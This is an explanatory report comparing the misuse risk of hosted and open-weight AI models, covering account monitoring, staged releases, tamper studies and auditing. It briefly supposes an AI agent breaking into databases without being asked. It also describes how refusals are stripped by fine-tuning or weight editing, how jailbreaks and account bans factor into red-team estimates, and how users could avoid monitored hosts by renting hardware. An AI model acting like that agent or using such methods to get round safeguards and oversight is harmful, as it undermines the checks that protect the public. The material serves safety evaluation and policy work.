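Monitoring an account over time normally requires keeping a record of its activity. Banks, hospitals and law firms often don't want their AI provider to keep their data, and some have contracts that guarantee "zero data retention". Anthropic's older safeguards for these customers checked only one request at a time, so they could miss the kind of project that Brown and colleagues studied.

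Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic introduced a system in September 2026 that combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Pogorelec describes a test version that opened in November. The customer keeps the conversations in its own cloud storage and encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic's software, or the cloud provider's, looks for suspicious patterns across requests, but no employee of either company can read the text. When the software finds a pattern, it creates an alert that contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security team can collect and investigate the alert.

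This removes one objection to monitoring, that strangers will read confidential work. Customers still have to accept that a program analyses everything they write. They also become the only people who can read a flagged conversation and judge whether the alarm was false. That is sensible when the danger comes from one employee, or from an AI agent that starts breaking into databases without being asked to. If the customer itself is a front for criminals, alerting its security team achieves nothing. The provider then has to be willing to cut off the customer based on a pattern that none of the provider's staff can inspect.

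Refusal has a privacy advantage over monitoring. A model can decline a request without anyone identifying the user or keeping a record of the request. A provider that relies on monitoring has to collect more information about all its users, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and thieves or governments may want that information.

### What hosts of open-weight models could monitor

Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware, so many users send their requests to a company that hosts the model. That company can restore most of the safeguards lost in a download.

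Amazon's Ergo is a recent example. Amazon (2026) published the weights on 1 December, and Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that customers can use the model through Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, or download it and run it on their own hardware. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, the model has 1.1 trillion weights. Even at four bits per weight, they need about 550 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Amazon also wouldn't have to build account monitoring from nothing, since Pogorelec notes that it operates the safeguards when customers use Claude through Bedrock with Anthropic's new system.

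How much a host can see depends on the service it sells. A company that runs the model and charges by the token handles every prompt and answer. A company that rents out bare machines knows who pays and how hard the processors are working, but normally not what the customer asks the model. Bengio and colleagues say developers can monitor AI systems through hardware as well as prompts, internal computations and outputs. Hardware signals might reveal that someone is running a large model, but not whether they are using it to prepare an attack.

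There seems to be no public figure for the share of open-weight use that goes through hosts. Each host can count its own requests, but nobody can count the requests run on private machines. The share is probably high for models of Ergo's size and much lower for small ones that fit on a laptop. It would also be a poor guide to how much misuse goes through hosts, because people who misuse models have more reason than others to avoid being monitored.

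Honest customers also avoid hosts. Gupta observes in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that businesses accept the higher cost of running Ergo themselves to keep their data in house. Running a private copy is therefore not a sign of bad intentions. Hosts that monitored too intrusively would drive some of these businesses away and then be unable to monitor them at all.

A determined user could avoid a monitored host by renting hardware and running Ergo on it. Eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold Ergo's weights at four bits, and would cost $576 a day at an assumed rent of $3 an hour per processor. The user could also choose a smaller model, or a host in a country that doesn't require monitoring. The developer of a closed model decides which companies may host it and can insist on safeguards, but once weights are public, any company with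 the hardware can host them.

In a hypothetical example, 80 of 100 offenders use monitored hosts and the other 20 run private copies. The hosts detect and ban 60 of the 80 in time. If half of those banned then rent a machine to run their own copy or find a less careful host, monitoring has stopped 30 of the 100. Hosts could stop more by sharing the names of banned customers, but then one host's false alarm could shut an innocent person out of all of them.

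Monitoring by hosts is still useful, because many offenders won't go to the trouble of avoiding it. But when a developer estimates the risk of a download, it should assume that monitoring helps only with offenders who would stay with a monitored host. The share who would stay is likely to be smallest among people planning the worst crimes, because they have the strongest reason to spend the $576.

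## What a staged release can show before the weights are published

Nobody can monitor a model on other people's machines, but a developer can watch how people use the hosted version before publishing the weights. If few of them misuse it, the developer may take this as evidence that the downloadable version will be safe. How useful that evidence is depends on who the early users are and whether the developer still has time to act on it.

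### What each stage can test

Thinking Machines proposes widening access step by step, each time choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. The steps need not follow a fixed order or end with published weights. The company promises to set stop conditions later, so the ones in this table are suggestions based on each stage's purpose.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can still reverse | What should stop progress |
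|---|---|---|---|
| Selected testers | What experts can get the model to do | Access, but not what testers have learned | A dangerous ability that defenders aren't ready for |
| Monitored public access | How strangers use the model and try to misuse it | Access, filters and the model itself | Serious attempts at misuse that only the filters stopped |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What customers can turn the model into | Access to every variant | A cheap variant that would exceed the risk limit |
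| Research access to internals | How easily someone can remove the built-in safeguards | Access, unless a copy leaks | Easy removal from a model with a dangerous ability |
| Published weights | What unsupervised users do, if anyone reports it | Nothing that people have already copied | Too late for this model, but not for the next one |

Developers choose testers partly because they trust them. If none of these testers misuses the model, that is evidence of good vetting, but it does not indicate how often the public would misuse the model.

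During public access, the developer should count the attempts its filters block as well as the ones that succeed. If the filters block all of 400 requests for help with a weapon, the hosted service has worked perfectly. But a downloaded copy doesn't have those filters, so the developer should consider all 400 requests when deciding whether to publish the weights.

Hosted fine-tuning comes closer to what a downloader can do. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer that uses it to test a model before releasing the weights will usually not want to restrict the training examples, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data. But a developer that lets customers build harmful variants may help some of them commit crimes, so it needs to monitor the variants and be ready to shut them down.

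A developer may learn most about the worst case from research access, because these tests don't depend on criminals signing up. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. A vetted team could attack a new model in the same way before its release, and the developer could still keep the weights private if the team succeeded.

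Casper and colleagues also discuss split deployment, in which part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server, so the developer can cut the user off. However, attackers may be able to reconstruct the part on the server, and sending data back and forth slows the model down. They also discuss encrypting the model so that it works only with inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing tools for this can handle models with tens of millions of weights, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion.

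### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made the term "staged release" familiar with GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 it published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, and held back the larger ones, citing fears that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

OpenAI and its partners used the nine months to study how convincing readers found the text and how well software could detect it. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse. But by then outsiders had published their own replication of the full model, so continuing to withhold the original would have achieved little.

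Each step of OpenAI's staged release made another set of weights permanently public. OpenAI could learn something about unsupervised use, but only from weaker models, and it couldn't fix the copies people had already downloaded. A developer that starts with a hosted service can observe how people use the full model, but only under supervision. Neither method shows how people will use the strongest version without supervision.

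The lack of reported misuse of GPT-2 is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-2 could hardly have helped anyone commit a serious crime.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in 2026 to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, because both companies promoted their safety worries while withholding the model. The comparison is a fair warning about publicity, but OpenAI was mostly worried about what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Mythos had already found real flaws in widely used software.

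### Early access for defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

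Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Part of the delay was normal, since the usual period before public disclosure is 90 days, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the number of candidate flaws at more than 29,000, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000.

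A harsher assessment from the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since 8 September.

These figures probably understate how many flaws have been fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger covers only the open-source work, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Even so, a large backlog remains, and attackers with a comparable model could find many of the same flaws.

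Anthropic could have ended a partner's access at any time, and it held back a general release. In May it said this was because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Requiring such safeguards before a general release is a real stop condition, although Anthropic alone judged whether it had been met. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, and it predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Because Anthropic never planned to publish Mythos's weights, Glasswing is evidence about what defenders can do with a head start, not about whether publishing the weights would be safe.

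### Eleven days for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 24 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. It published them on 4 November, eleven days after the hosted launch.

The eleven days between K3.1 Pro's API release and the publication of its weights were long enough to learn whether people liked the model. By the time the weights came out, it led the open-weight models in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Outsiders could also test its hacking ability through the API, but they couldn't test how much Moonshot's removal of cyber data had reduced that ability.

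The company had less time to repair anything. It could have blocked a new jailbreak on its own service within days, but the block wouldn't have protected the downloadable weights. It might have managed another short round of refusal training, which a downloader could undo. Removing a skill from the model would have taken far longer. Defenders would have struggled too, since Anthropic says maintainers need two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw Mythos finds.

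Moonshot had followed almost the same timetable in July. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, with the weights due by the 27th. British and American government testers published their results on 23 July, but NIST says they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten tries. Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* that the weights nevertheless went live. AISI had planned to run its fuller comparison with other open models only after the weights were released.

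K3.1 Pro's weights were also already public when AISI found in its new hacking tests that the model matched Claude Mythos 5. Moonshot may have relied on its own tests before the launch and needed the eleven days only to prepare the files, in which case the interval was not a trial.

Governments may also need more time than this. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before the launch, and ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the draft was still open for comment. A rule that takes effect months later would come after people had already downloaded the weights.

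### What no confirmed misuse means

Suppose that 20,000 people use a hosted model and the provider confirms no misuse. If a share *p* of users are misusers, and each account is independent of the others, then

chance of finding none = (1 − *p*)^20,000.

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 20,000. The provider can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, which would still allow 150 misusers among a million downloaders. The true number could be zero, but the trial can't show that. For any large number of clean accounts *n*, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, so the provider would need 200,000 clean accounts to lower the limit from 150 misusers per million to 15. A single confirmed misuser among the 20,000 accounts would raise it from 150 to about 237.

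In the earlier invented example, 60% of people who tried to misuse the strong published model got working help, and 1% of those succeeded. If all 150 misusers tried within a year, they would cause 150 × 60% × 1% = 0.9 incidents, just under the limit of one. This estimate generously assumes that the provider detects every misuser and that downloaders resemble hosted users. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

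| Assumption | Misusers per million downloaders, at most | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Provider detects all misusers | 150 | 0.9 |
| Provider detects one in five | 750 | 4.5 |
| One in five, and misuse is five times as common among downloaders | 3,750 | 22.5 |

The length of the trial also matters. If the provider watched the accounts for only eleven days, and new misusers appear at a steady rate, the 150 becomes about 7,400 over 540 days, which is how long people kept using the published model in an earlier example.

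### Why watched users are a poor sample

A larger trial would reduce the uncertainty from chance but not the bias in who takes part. With 20 million clean accounts, the formula would give an upper limit of less than one misuser per million, but the provider would know almost nothing about people who had avoided the service because it was monitored.

Announcing when the weights will be released makes it easier to avoid monitoring. Someone planning a crime with K3.1 Pro had to wait only eleven days to use it without Moonshot watching. The most careful offenders, who are probably also among the most dangerous, have the strongest reason to wait.

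People who do join the trial may behave differently once they have the weights. An employee who knows the provider keeps logs may hold back questions they would ask a private copy. Even people whose intentions haven't changed could do more harm with a copy they can retrain.

A developer can also draw the wrong conclusion from the first weeks after publication. 问舟 notes that K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far more than an ordinary home computer can handle. The earliest users are therefore likely to be companies with suitable hardware. Individual offenders may arrive later, when somebody offers cheap access to an altered copy. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects a criminal market in such services to develop.

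Developers can get better evidence by studying what people have done with similar models that are already public. Researchers can find altered copies on download sites and trace them to the original model, although Casper and colleagues warn that the spread and use of open models are difficult to track. Researchers will miss private copies, but they will see what people do when no provider supervises them.

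### Buying time or going through the motions

A staged release may give defenders time to prepare, even if it can't show that a download will be safe. If, for example, defenders repaired 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month, about 48% of the flaws would be left after seven months and about 96% after eleven days. An eleven-day delay would therefore make hardly any difference.

Defenders had roughly seven months between the start of Glasswing and the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights. The large companies that joined early probably benefited a good deal. But Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will need the most advanced cyber tools, and by June it had admitted only about 200 organisations. Saxe objects that Anthropic was keeping defenders away from a closely monitored model while attackers could use unmonitored open ones.

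Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes further, arguing that open models are already so useful for attacks that restricting the best closed ones no longer keeps these abilities from attackers. This is a good objection to long delays for models no better than existing downloads, but it is less convincing for models well ahead of them, because defenders can use the months before open models catch up. Defenders gain most if access spreads quickly among them. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, it began to do so in October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals.

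A stage becomes a formality when no result would change the release date. Competition makes this likely, since a developer that delays promised weights will lose some customers to a rival. Announcing a release date before outsiders have tested the model adds to the pressure to release on schedule. A developer could resist that pressure by promising to publish the weights only after certain tests and stating in advance which results would make it keep them private.

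For hacking, one such condition could be that defenders have patched a given share of the serious flaws the model found. Thinking Machines lists how to measure readiness as an open question, and Glasswing shows why it is hard to answer. A developer would think defenders were nearly ready if it looked at Firefox, but that they had barely started if it looked at the open-source ledger.

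## How an auditor could compare hosted and downloadable models

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could promise to show that the download is as safe as the hosted service. Comparing refusal scores, the share of harmful requests each version declines, would be the simplest test, but it would only show whether the two versions respond alike to someone who asks once and gives up. It wouldn't measure how much knowledge each model contains, which determines the danger once someone has trained the refusals away.

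### Equal refusals, unequal knowledge

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) measured the capabilities that refusals can hide. They removed the safeguards from models in two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and compared each model before and after. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights.

Ideally they would have asked real weapons questions and had experts mark the answers, but they knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could have been dangerous. They multiplied two easier measurements instead:

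effective dangerous capability = accuracy on related questions × share of harmful requests answered.

The accuracy comes from WMDP, a multiple-choice test whose questions are close to weapons work or hacking but harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. To measure compliance, an automated judge checked whether the models complied with openly harmful requests, including 283 about biological weapons. The "safety gap" is how much the product of accuracy and compliance changes when the safeguards are removed.

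The table gives the biology results for Llama. The team removed the safeguards by fine-tuning each model on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers.

| Weights | Requests answered, as released | Requests answered, after fine-tuning | Capability, as released | Capability, after fine-tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
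| 8 billion | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The smallest and largest models refused harmful requests at almost the same rate when Meta released them. After tampering, the largest had about twice the dangerous capability of the smallest, because it had more knowledge and complied more often.

The gap narrows at 70 billion weights because that model already answered 18% of harmful requests as released and so had fewer refusals to lose, not because it was safer after tampering. The smallest Qwen model is a more extreme case, answering 74% of the biology requests as released and 51% after the harmful fine-tuning. Its gap was therefore negative, while the largest Qwen model's gap was 0.60. A small gap can mean that a model's safeguards survive tampering or that it had almost none, so an auditor should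 judge a downloadable model by its capability after tampering.

That figure depends on how the testers tamper with the model. The team also edited the weights to suppress refusals without further training. This raised the 8-billion-weight Llama's score to 0.73, above the 0.68 that fine-tuning produced in a model fifty times as large. The team couldn't make a good version of the largest model this way. An auditor who tried only fine-tuning would have underestimated the smaller model's score by about a quarter.

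Honest customers can do much of the same damage by accident. After fine-tuning on 50 examples that contained only safe answers, the 8-billion-weight model answered 74% of biology requests, up from 0%.

These scores are better for ranking models than for measuring danger. A model with no relevant knowledge that answered every request would still score about 0.25, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The team also removed refusals but did not try to give the models new knowledge, which a well-funded attacker might do.

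### An audit in six steps

To compare two releases, an auditor has to find out what the same attacker could get from each. The audit could run as follows.

1. Choose one harm and one kind of attacker, and fix the attacker's skill, time and money before testing begins.
2. Test the hosted service with all its protections on, including identity checks, monitoring and bans.
3. Test the weights with every removable protection off, and again after skilled testers have trained them to be as harmful as possible.
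4. Measure how much help the attacker gets from each release, in the same units.
5. Convert that help into expected harm.
6. Compare both results with the risk limit, allowing for uncertainty.

Parts of this comparison already exist. Concordia AI's paired tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered some of the second step and the start of the third, and TamperBench offers a shared method for tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls on developers of open-weight models to use the established tests for closed models and then add others.

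A novice can use a copy of a downloadable model that a richer group has already altered and shared. The auditor should therefore set two budgets, one for the testers who alter the weights (say, $2 million) and a much smaller one for those who use the altered copy (say, $30,000).

For the fourth step, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three methods. Automated tests are cheap and repeatable, but they don't capture the way a person asks, tries something, fails and asks again. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to misuse the model, captures more of this. An uplift trial compares how well people with access to the model and a control group without it do at the same task.

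An uplift trial could compare the two releases directly if it had a third group. Suppose 5% of people with only the internet complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, compared with 7% of those using the hosted service and 15% of those using the altered weights. By the usual statistical standards, the auditor would need about 140 people in each group to reliably detect the download's ten-point increase, but about 2,200 to detect the hosted service's two-point increase. A trial of ordinary size could therefore reveal a dangerous download, but it would be too small to show that a hosted service adds almost nothing.

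Tests of this kind measure what a model can do, but they provide little evidence about how many people would try to cause harm or how well society would cope. Tse and colleagues include both factors when they estimate harm, so in the fifth step the auditor has to get estimates of them from other sources.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out much of the third step before it published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger version, with 117 billion weights, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the threshold for that danger and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

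The study assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can't build a comparable model from scratch but can do a lot of further training on a finished one. The team used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which few outsiders could match.

They began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some adjustment the model kept its general abilities. For the biology version, they also trained the model to search the web while it worked, and gave it public and private biology datasets. In early tests, it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

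They compared the result with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" danger threshold, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Better | Worse | Too close to separate |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | Worse | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
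| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The version meant for release scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them. The retrained version scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%. A reviewer could not have learned from the first score what someone who downloaded the model could obtain from it.

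The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports results for the final version instead of a nearly finished one, shows o3 ahead on that test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web search.

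For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a hacker breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They let it use the web but blocked sites that contained solutions. The training helped little. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and finished three points below o3's. Neither model completed any of five attacks on simulated networks without hints.

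Wallace and colleagues give several reasons. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals didn't help. The retrained model didn't try to search the web in 74% of its attempts, and searching helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, and the model had already been trained extensively in such skills. Other methods, such as imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, added no more than four points.

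Repeated attempts could have made up for some of this. The team roughly estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but hundreds of failures on a live system might well attract attention.

### What the gpt-oss study did and didn't compare

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI also concluded that the release wouldn't significantly advance the dangerous biology skills of open models, since on most tests at least one existing open model scored close to the retrained model. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to go ahead with the release. By the time Casper and colleagues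 wrote about it, people were downloading the released model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

The answer to OpenAI's second question depended partly on timing. SecureBio had found the retrained model generally better than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open-weight comparison at the time. While OpenAI was still testing, Moonshot and Alibaba released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI found both competitive with its retrained model. This made the risk added by gpt-oss look smaller, even though the model's capabilities had not changed.

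The comparison with open-weight models was also biased in a way that made gpt-oss look worse. The team retrained only its own model, and the other three might have scored higher after the same retraining. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little.

The comparison with o3 is about the models' abilities, so it is less useful for deciding whether a download is as safe as a hosted service. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that answers everything, as an upper estimate of what people could extract from the hosted model. They didn't measure how much help people could get from o3 with its filters, monitoring and bans in place. A retrained gpt-oss could be slightly weaker than o3 without these safeguards and still give a criminal much more help than the hosted service does.

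One outside reviewer suggested a test that would have come closer. It would have scored a closed model's refusals as zero, then replaced them with an open model's answers to show what the download added for someone the hosted service had turned away. OpenAI declined because its closed models hardly ever refused the test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins. That was a reasonable objection to this test, but it also shows that harmless questions can't measure protections that respond only to harmful ones. An auditor needs harmless questions to measure what a model knows and harmful ones to measure those protections.

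### From test results to expected harm

The most complete published method for hosted models is a safety case, the structured argument mentioned earlier. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes its main contribution as connecting test results to a numerical estimate of risk.

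The developer has experts write a set of requests that represent a whole criminal project. It then pays a red team to get useful answers to them from the guarded service, and records how long each tester takes. Constant bans would make the testing slow and the results erratic, so the developer only tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to replace the account to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If a tester spends 40 days finding jailbreaks and would have lost ten accounts that each take two days to replace, the total is 60 days.

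The developer then assumes that an attacker makes the same requests as before but needs longer to get them answered:

time needed with safeguards = time needed without them + time spent evading them.

Safeguards prevent harm in this model because some people give up before they succeed. Experts estimate how many people begin a project each year, how long they would be willing to spend on it, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The developer puts these estimates into the earlier formula for residual risk, averaging the chance of success over the different amounts of time people would spend. Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm that would occur without the AI system, but the examples below assume that nobody could succeed without it.

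Suppose 100 people a year begin a project that takes 30 days with an unguarded model. If 20% of them are prepared to spend that long, and 10% of those who finish succeed, there are 100 × 20% × 10% = 2 incidents a year. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, and only 2% of people are prepared to spend the full 90, the number of incidents falls to 100 × 2% × 10% = 0.2 a year.

The safety case states what must be true for such an estimate to hold. The model must not add to the risk in a way the tests didn't cover. The red team must be at least as skilled and well equipped as real attackers and have good reason to try hard. The model must behave the same way in the test as it does in use. The developer must also keep the safeguards working, which Clymer and colleagues address with continuous testing and a promise to correct any dangerous weakening within a month.

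The one-month figure is arbitrary, but it was checked with a simulation in which one jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With the example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit because each project takes a long time. The developer would have time to repair the service or close it. A month would be far too slow for a crime that takes a few days.

Clymer and colleagues wrote their example for hosted services only. Much of it would also work for weights, but the evidence would change.

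| What the developer must show | Evidence for a hosted service | Evidence for published weights |
|---|---|---|
| The testers were good enough | A paid red team attacks the guarded service | A skilled team retrains the model on a large budget |
| The safeguards slow attackers down | Time spent on jailbreaks and new accounts | Time needed to find and run an altered copy, which may be close to zero |
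| The risk will stay under the limit | Continuous testing and prompt repairs | Enough margin to cover every later attack |

The difference in the last row matters most. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or check it. For published weights, reassessment can only inform the developer's next release.

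### One limit and two releases

Suppose a developer wants to host its full model and publish the weights of a second version trained without the most dangerous biology data. The limit for each release is one incident a year. The hosted service is the one in the previous example. For the download, the auditor assumes that evading the safeguards takes no time, because somebody will share a copy without them. A skilled team has tried to restore the missing knowledge, and the auditor estimates that 1.5% of people who finish a project with the altered copy would succeed.

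| | Hosted service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| People who begin in a year | 100 | 100 |
| Share who persist to the end | 2% | 20% |
| Share of those who succeed | 10% | 1.5% |
| Average estimate of incidents a year | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 90% range | 0.05 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 1.5 |

The range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure, with a 5% chance that the figure is higher and 5% that it is lower. The hosted figure would reach the top of its range if twice as many people began and twice the share persisted: 200 × 4% × 10% = 0.8. The figure for the weights would reach the top of its range if twice as many people began and the success rate was 3.75%, perhaps because someone restored more knowledge than the testers did: 200 × 20% × 3.75% = 1.5.

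Both averages are well under the limit of one incident a year, so a regulator that went by averages would allow both releases. If the regulator wants to be 95% confident that a release stays under the limit, the auditor can certify only the hosted service. The download has a 5% chance of causing more than 1.5 incidents a year, so its chance of causing more than one is at least 5%.

The ranges overlap so much that the downloadable model could easily be the safer of the two, but the auditor is refusing to certify it because the evidence is too weak. The developer can respond by improving either the evidence or the model. If further tests ruled out a success rate above 2.5%, for example, the top of the range would fall to 200 × 20% × 2.5% = 1, which just meets the limit. But if the true rate is 1.5%, a direct trial would need roughly 700 people to complete the project to rule out 2.5% with 95%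 confidence, so removing more of the dangerous knowledge might be cheaper.

The hosted model's certificate would expire if the provider stopped testing or weakened its filters. It would also depend on good protection against theft, since a stolen and widely shared copy of the full model would cause about two incidents a year. A certificate for downloadable weights could not have such conditions, because nobody could enforce them after the download.

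The same arithmetic explains why Tse and colleagues recommend extra precautions for open-weight models at a lower level of capability than for hosted ones. The hosted model can give finishers a 10% chance of success and still pass, but at that rate the downloadable model would lead to two incidents. A lower capability threshold for weights can therefore keep harm within the same limit. An auditor who has already tested the weights without their protections shouldn't also lower the limit on harm, because that would count the missing protections twice.

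### What testers can't observe

The hosted estimate depends heavily on deterrence, which is very hard to test. A red team can measure how long it takes to get past a filter, but not how many criminals would give up after a week or decide not to open an account that requires a passport. Paid testers don't risk prison and can't legally use stolen identities. Clymer and colleagues fill these gaps with expert judgement, and call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. If the share of people in the example who would persist for 90 days were 10% instead of 2%, the hosted service would reach the limit of one incident a year, even with the same red-team results.

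Past cases could help a little. A provider might count how many people stop after a first refusal or a request for identification, but some of them will have been curious rather than dangerous, and others will have moved to another model.

Deterrence matters less for downloadable weights because the user meets few obstacles, but any estimate of what that user could do depends on attacks that don't exist yet. OpenAI describes its hacking results as probable lower bounds because better tools or training could raise them. Wallace and colleagues had little specialist data, used simple tools, and didn't try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A downloaded model can also become more capable without any change to its weights when somebody writes better software for dividing a task among several copies.

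An auditor can allow for some of this by giving testers a larger budget than today's attackers have. If the price of computing halved every year, a training run that costs $4 million now would cost $500,000 in three years, so a test with a $4 million budget now would also cover groups with $500,000 then. But no budget covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. The auditor has to judge how much to allow for those, and should state that allowance as a separate figure so that others can disagree with it.

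Both problems get worse as the number of possible crimes grows. Clymer and colleagues warn that a set of test requests can't easily represent a danger that can arise in many different ways, and suggest testing cases that are especially easy or especially close to innocent work. If the safeguards work in those cases, they will probably work in others. This approach could suit a narrow part of biology, but hacking includes so many different tasks that the auditor's choice of cases might determine the result.

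### What the auditor needs to see

An auditor who can only send messages to a model can't carry out the third step. The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits and careful selection of training data the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models. For the weights, full access means the auditor can retrain them with no limits on the training examples. For the hosted service, the auditor would also need to know how the filters and bans work and how quickly staff respond to alerts, because a red team that has to work this out for itself may run out of time before a real attacker would.

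Giving an auditor a copy of unreleased weights creates another target for thieves, and the theft of a version deliberately retrained to be harmful would be worse than the theft of the original. OpenAI didn't release the versions it had retrained. An outside auditor could do the same kind of training on the developer's machines, under supervision that prevents copying but doesn't let the developer choose the tests.

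The outside review of the gpt-oss study fell well short of this. METR (2025) reviewed the method but didn't assess the model as a whole or advise on whether to publish it. OpenAI gave its reviewers an early draft, details of the training data and records of tests on o4-mini, an earlier model it had retrained in the same way. It would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR wasn't asked to consider an attacker with more resources, such as a biology company that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result for others to build on.

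The review still improved the study. OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and reported refusals separately from failures of ability. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent points.

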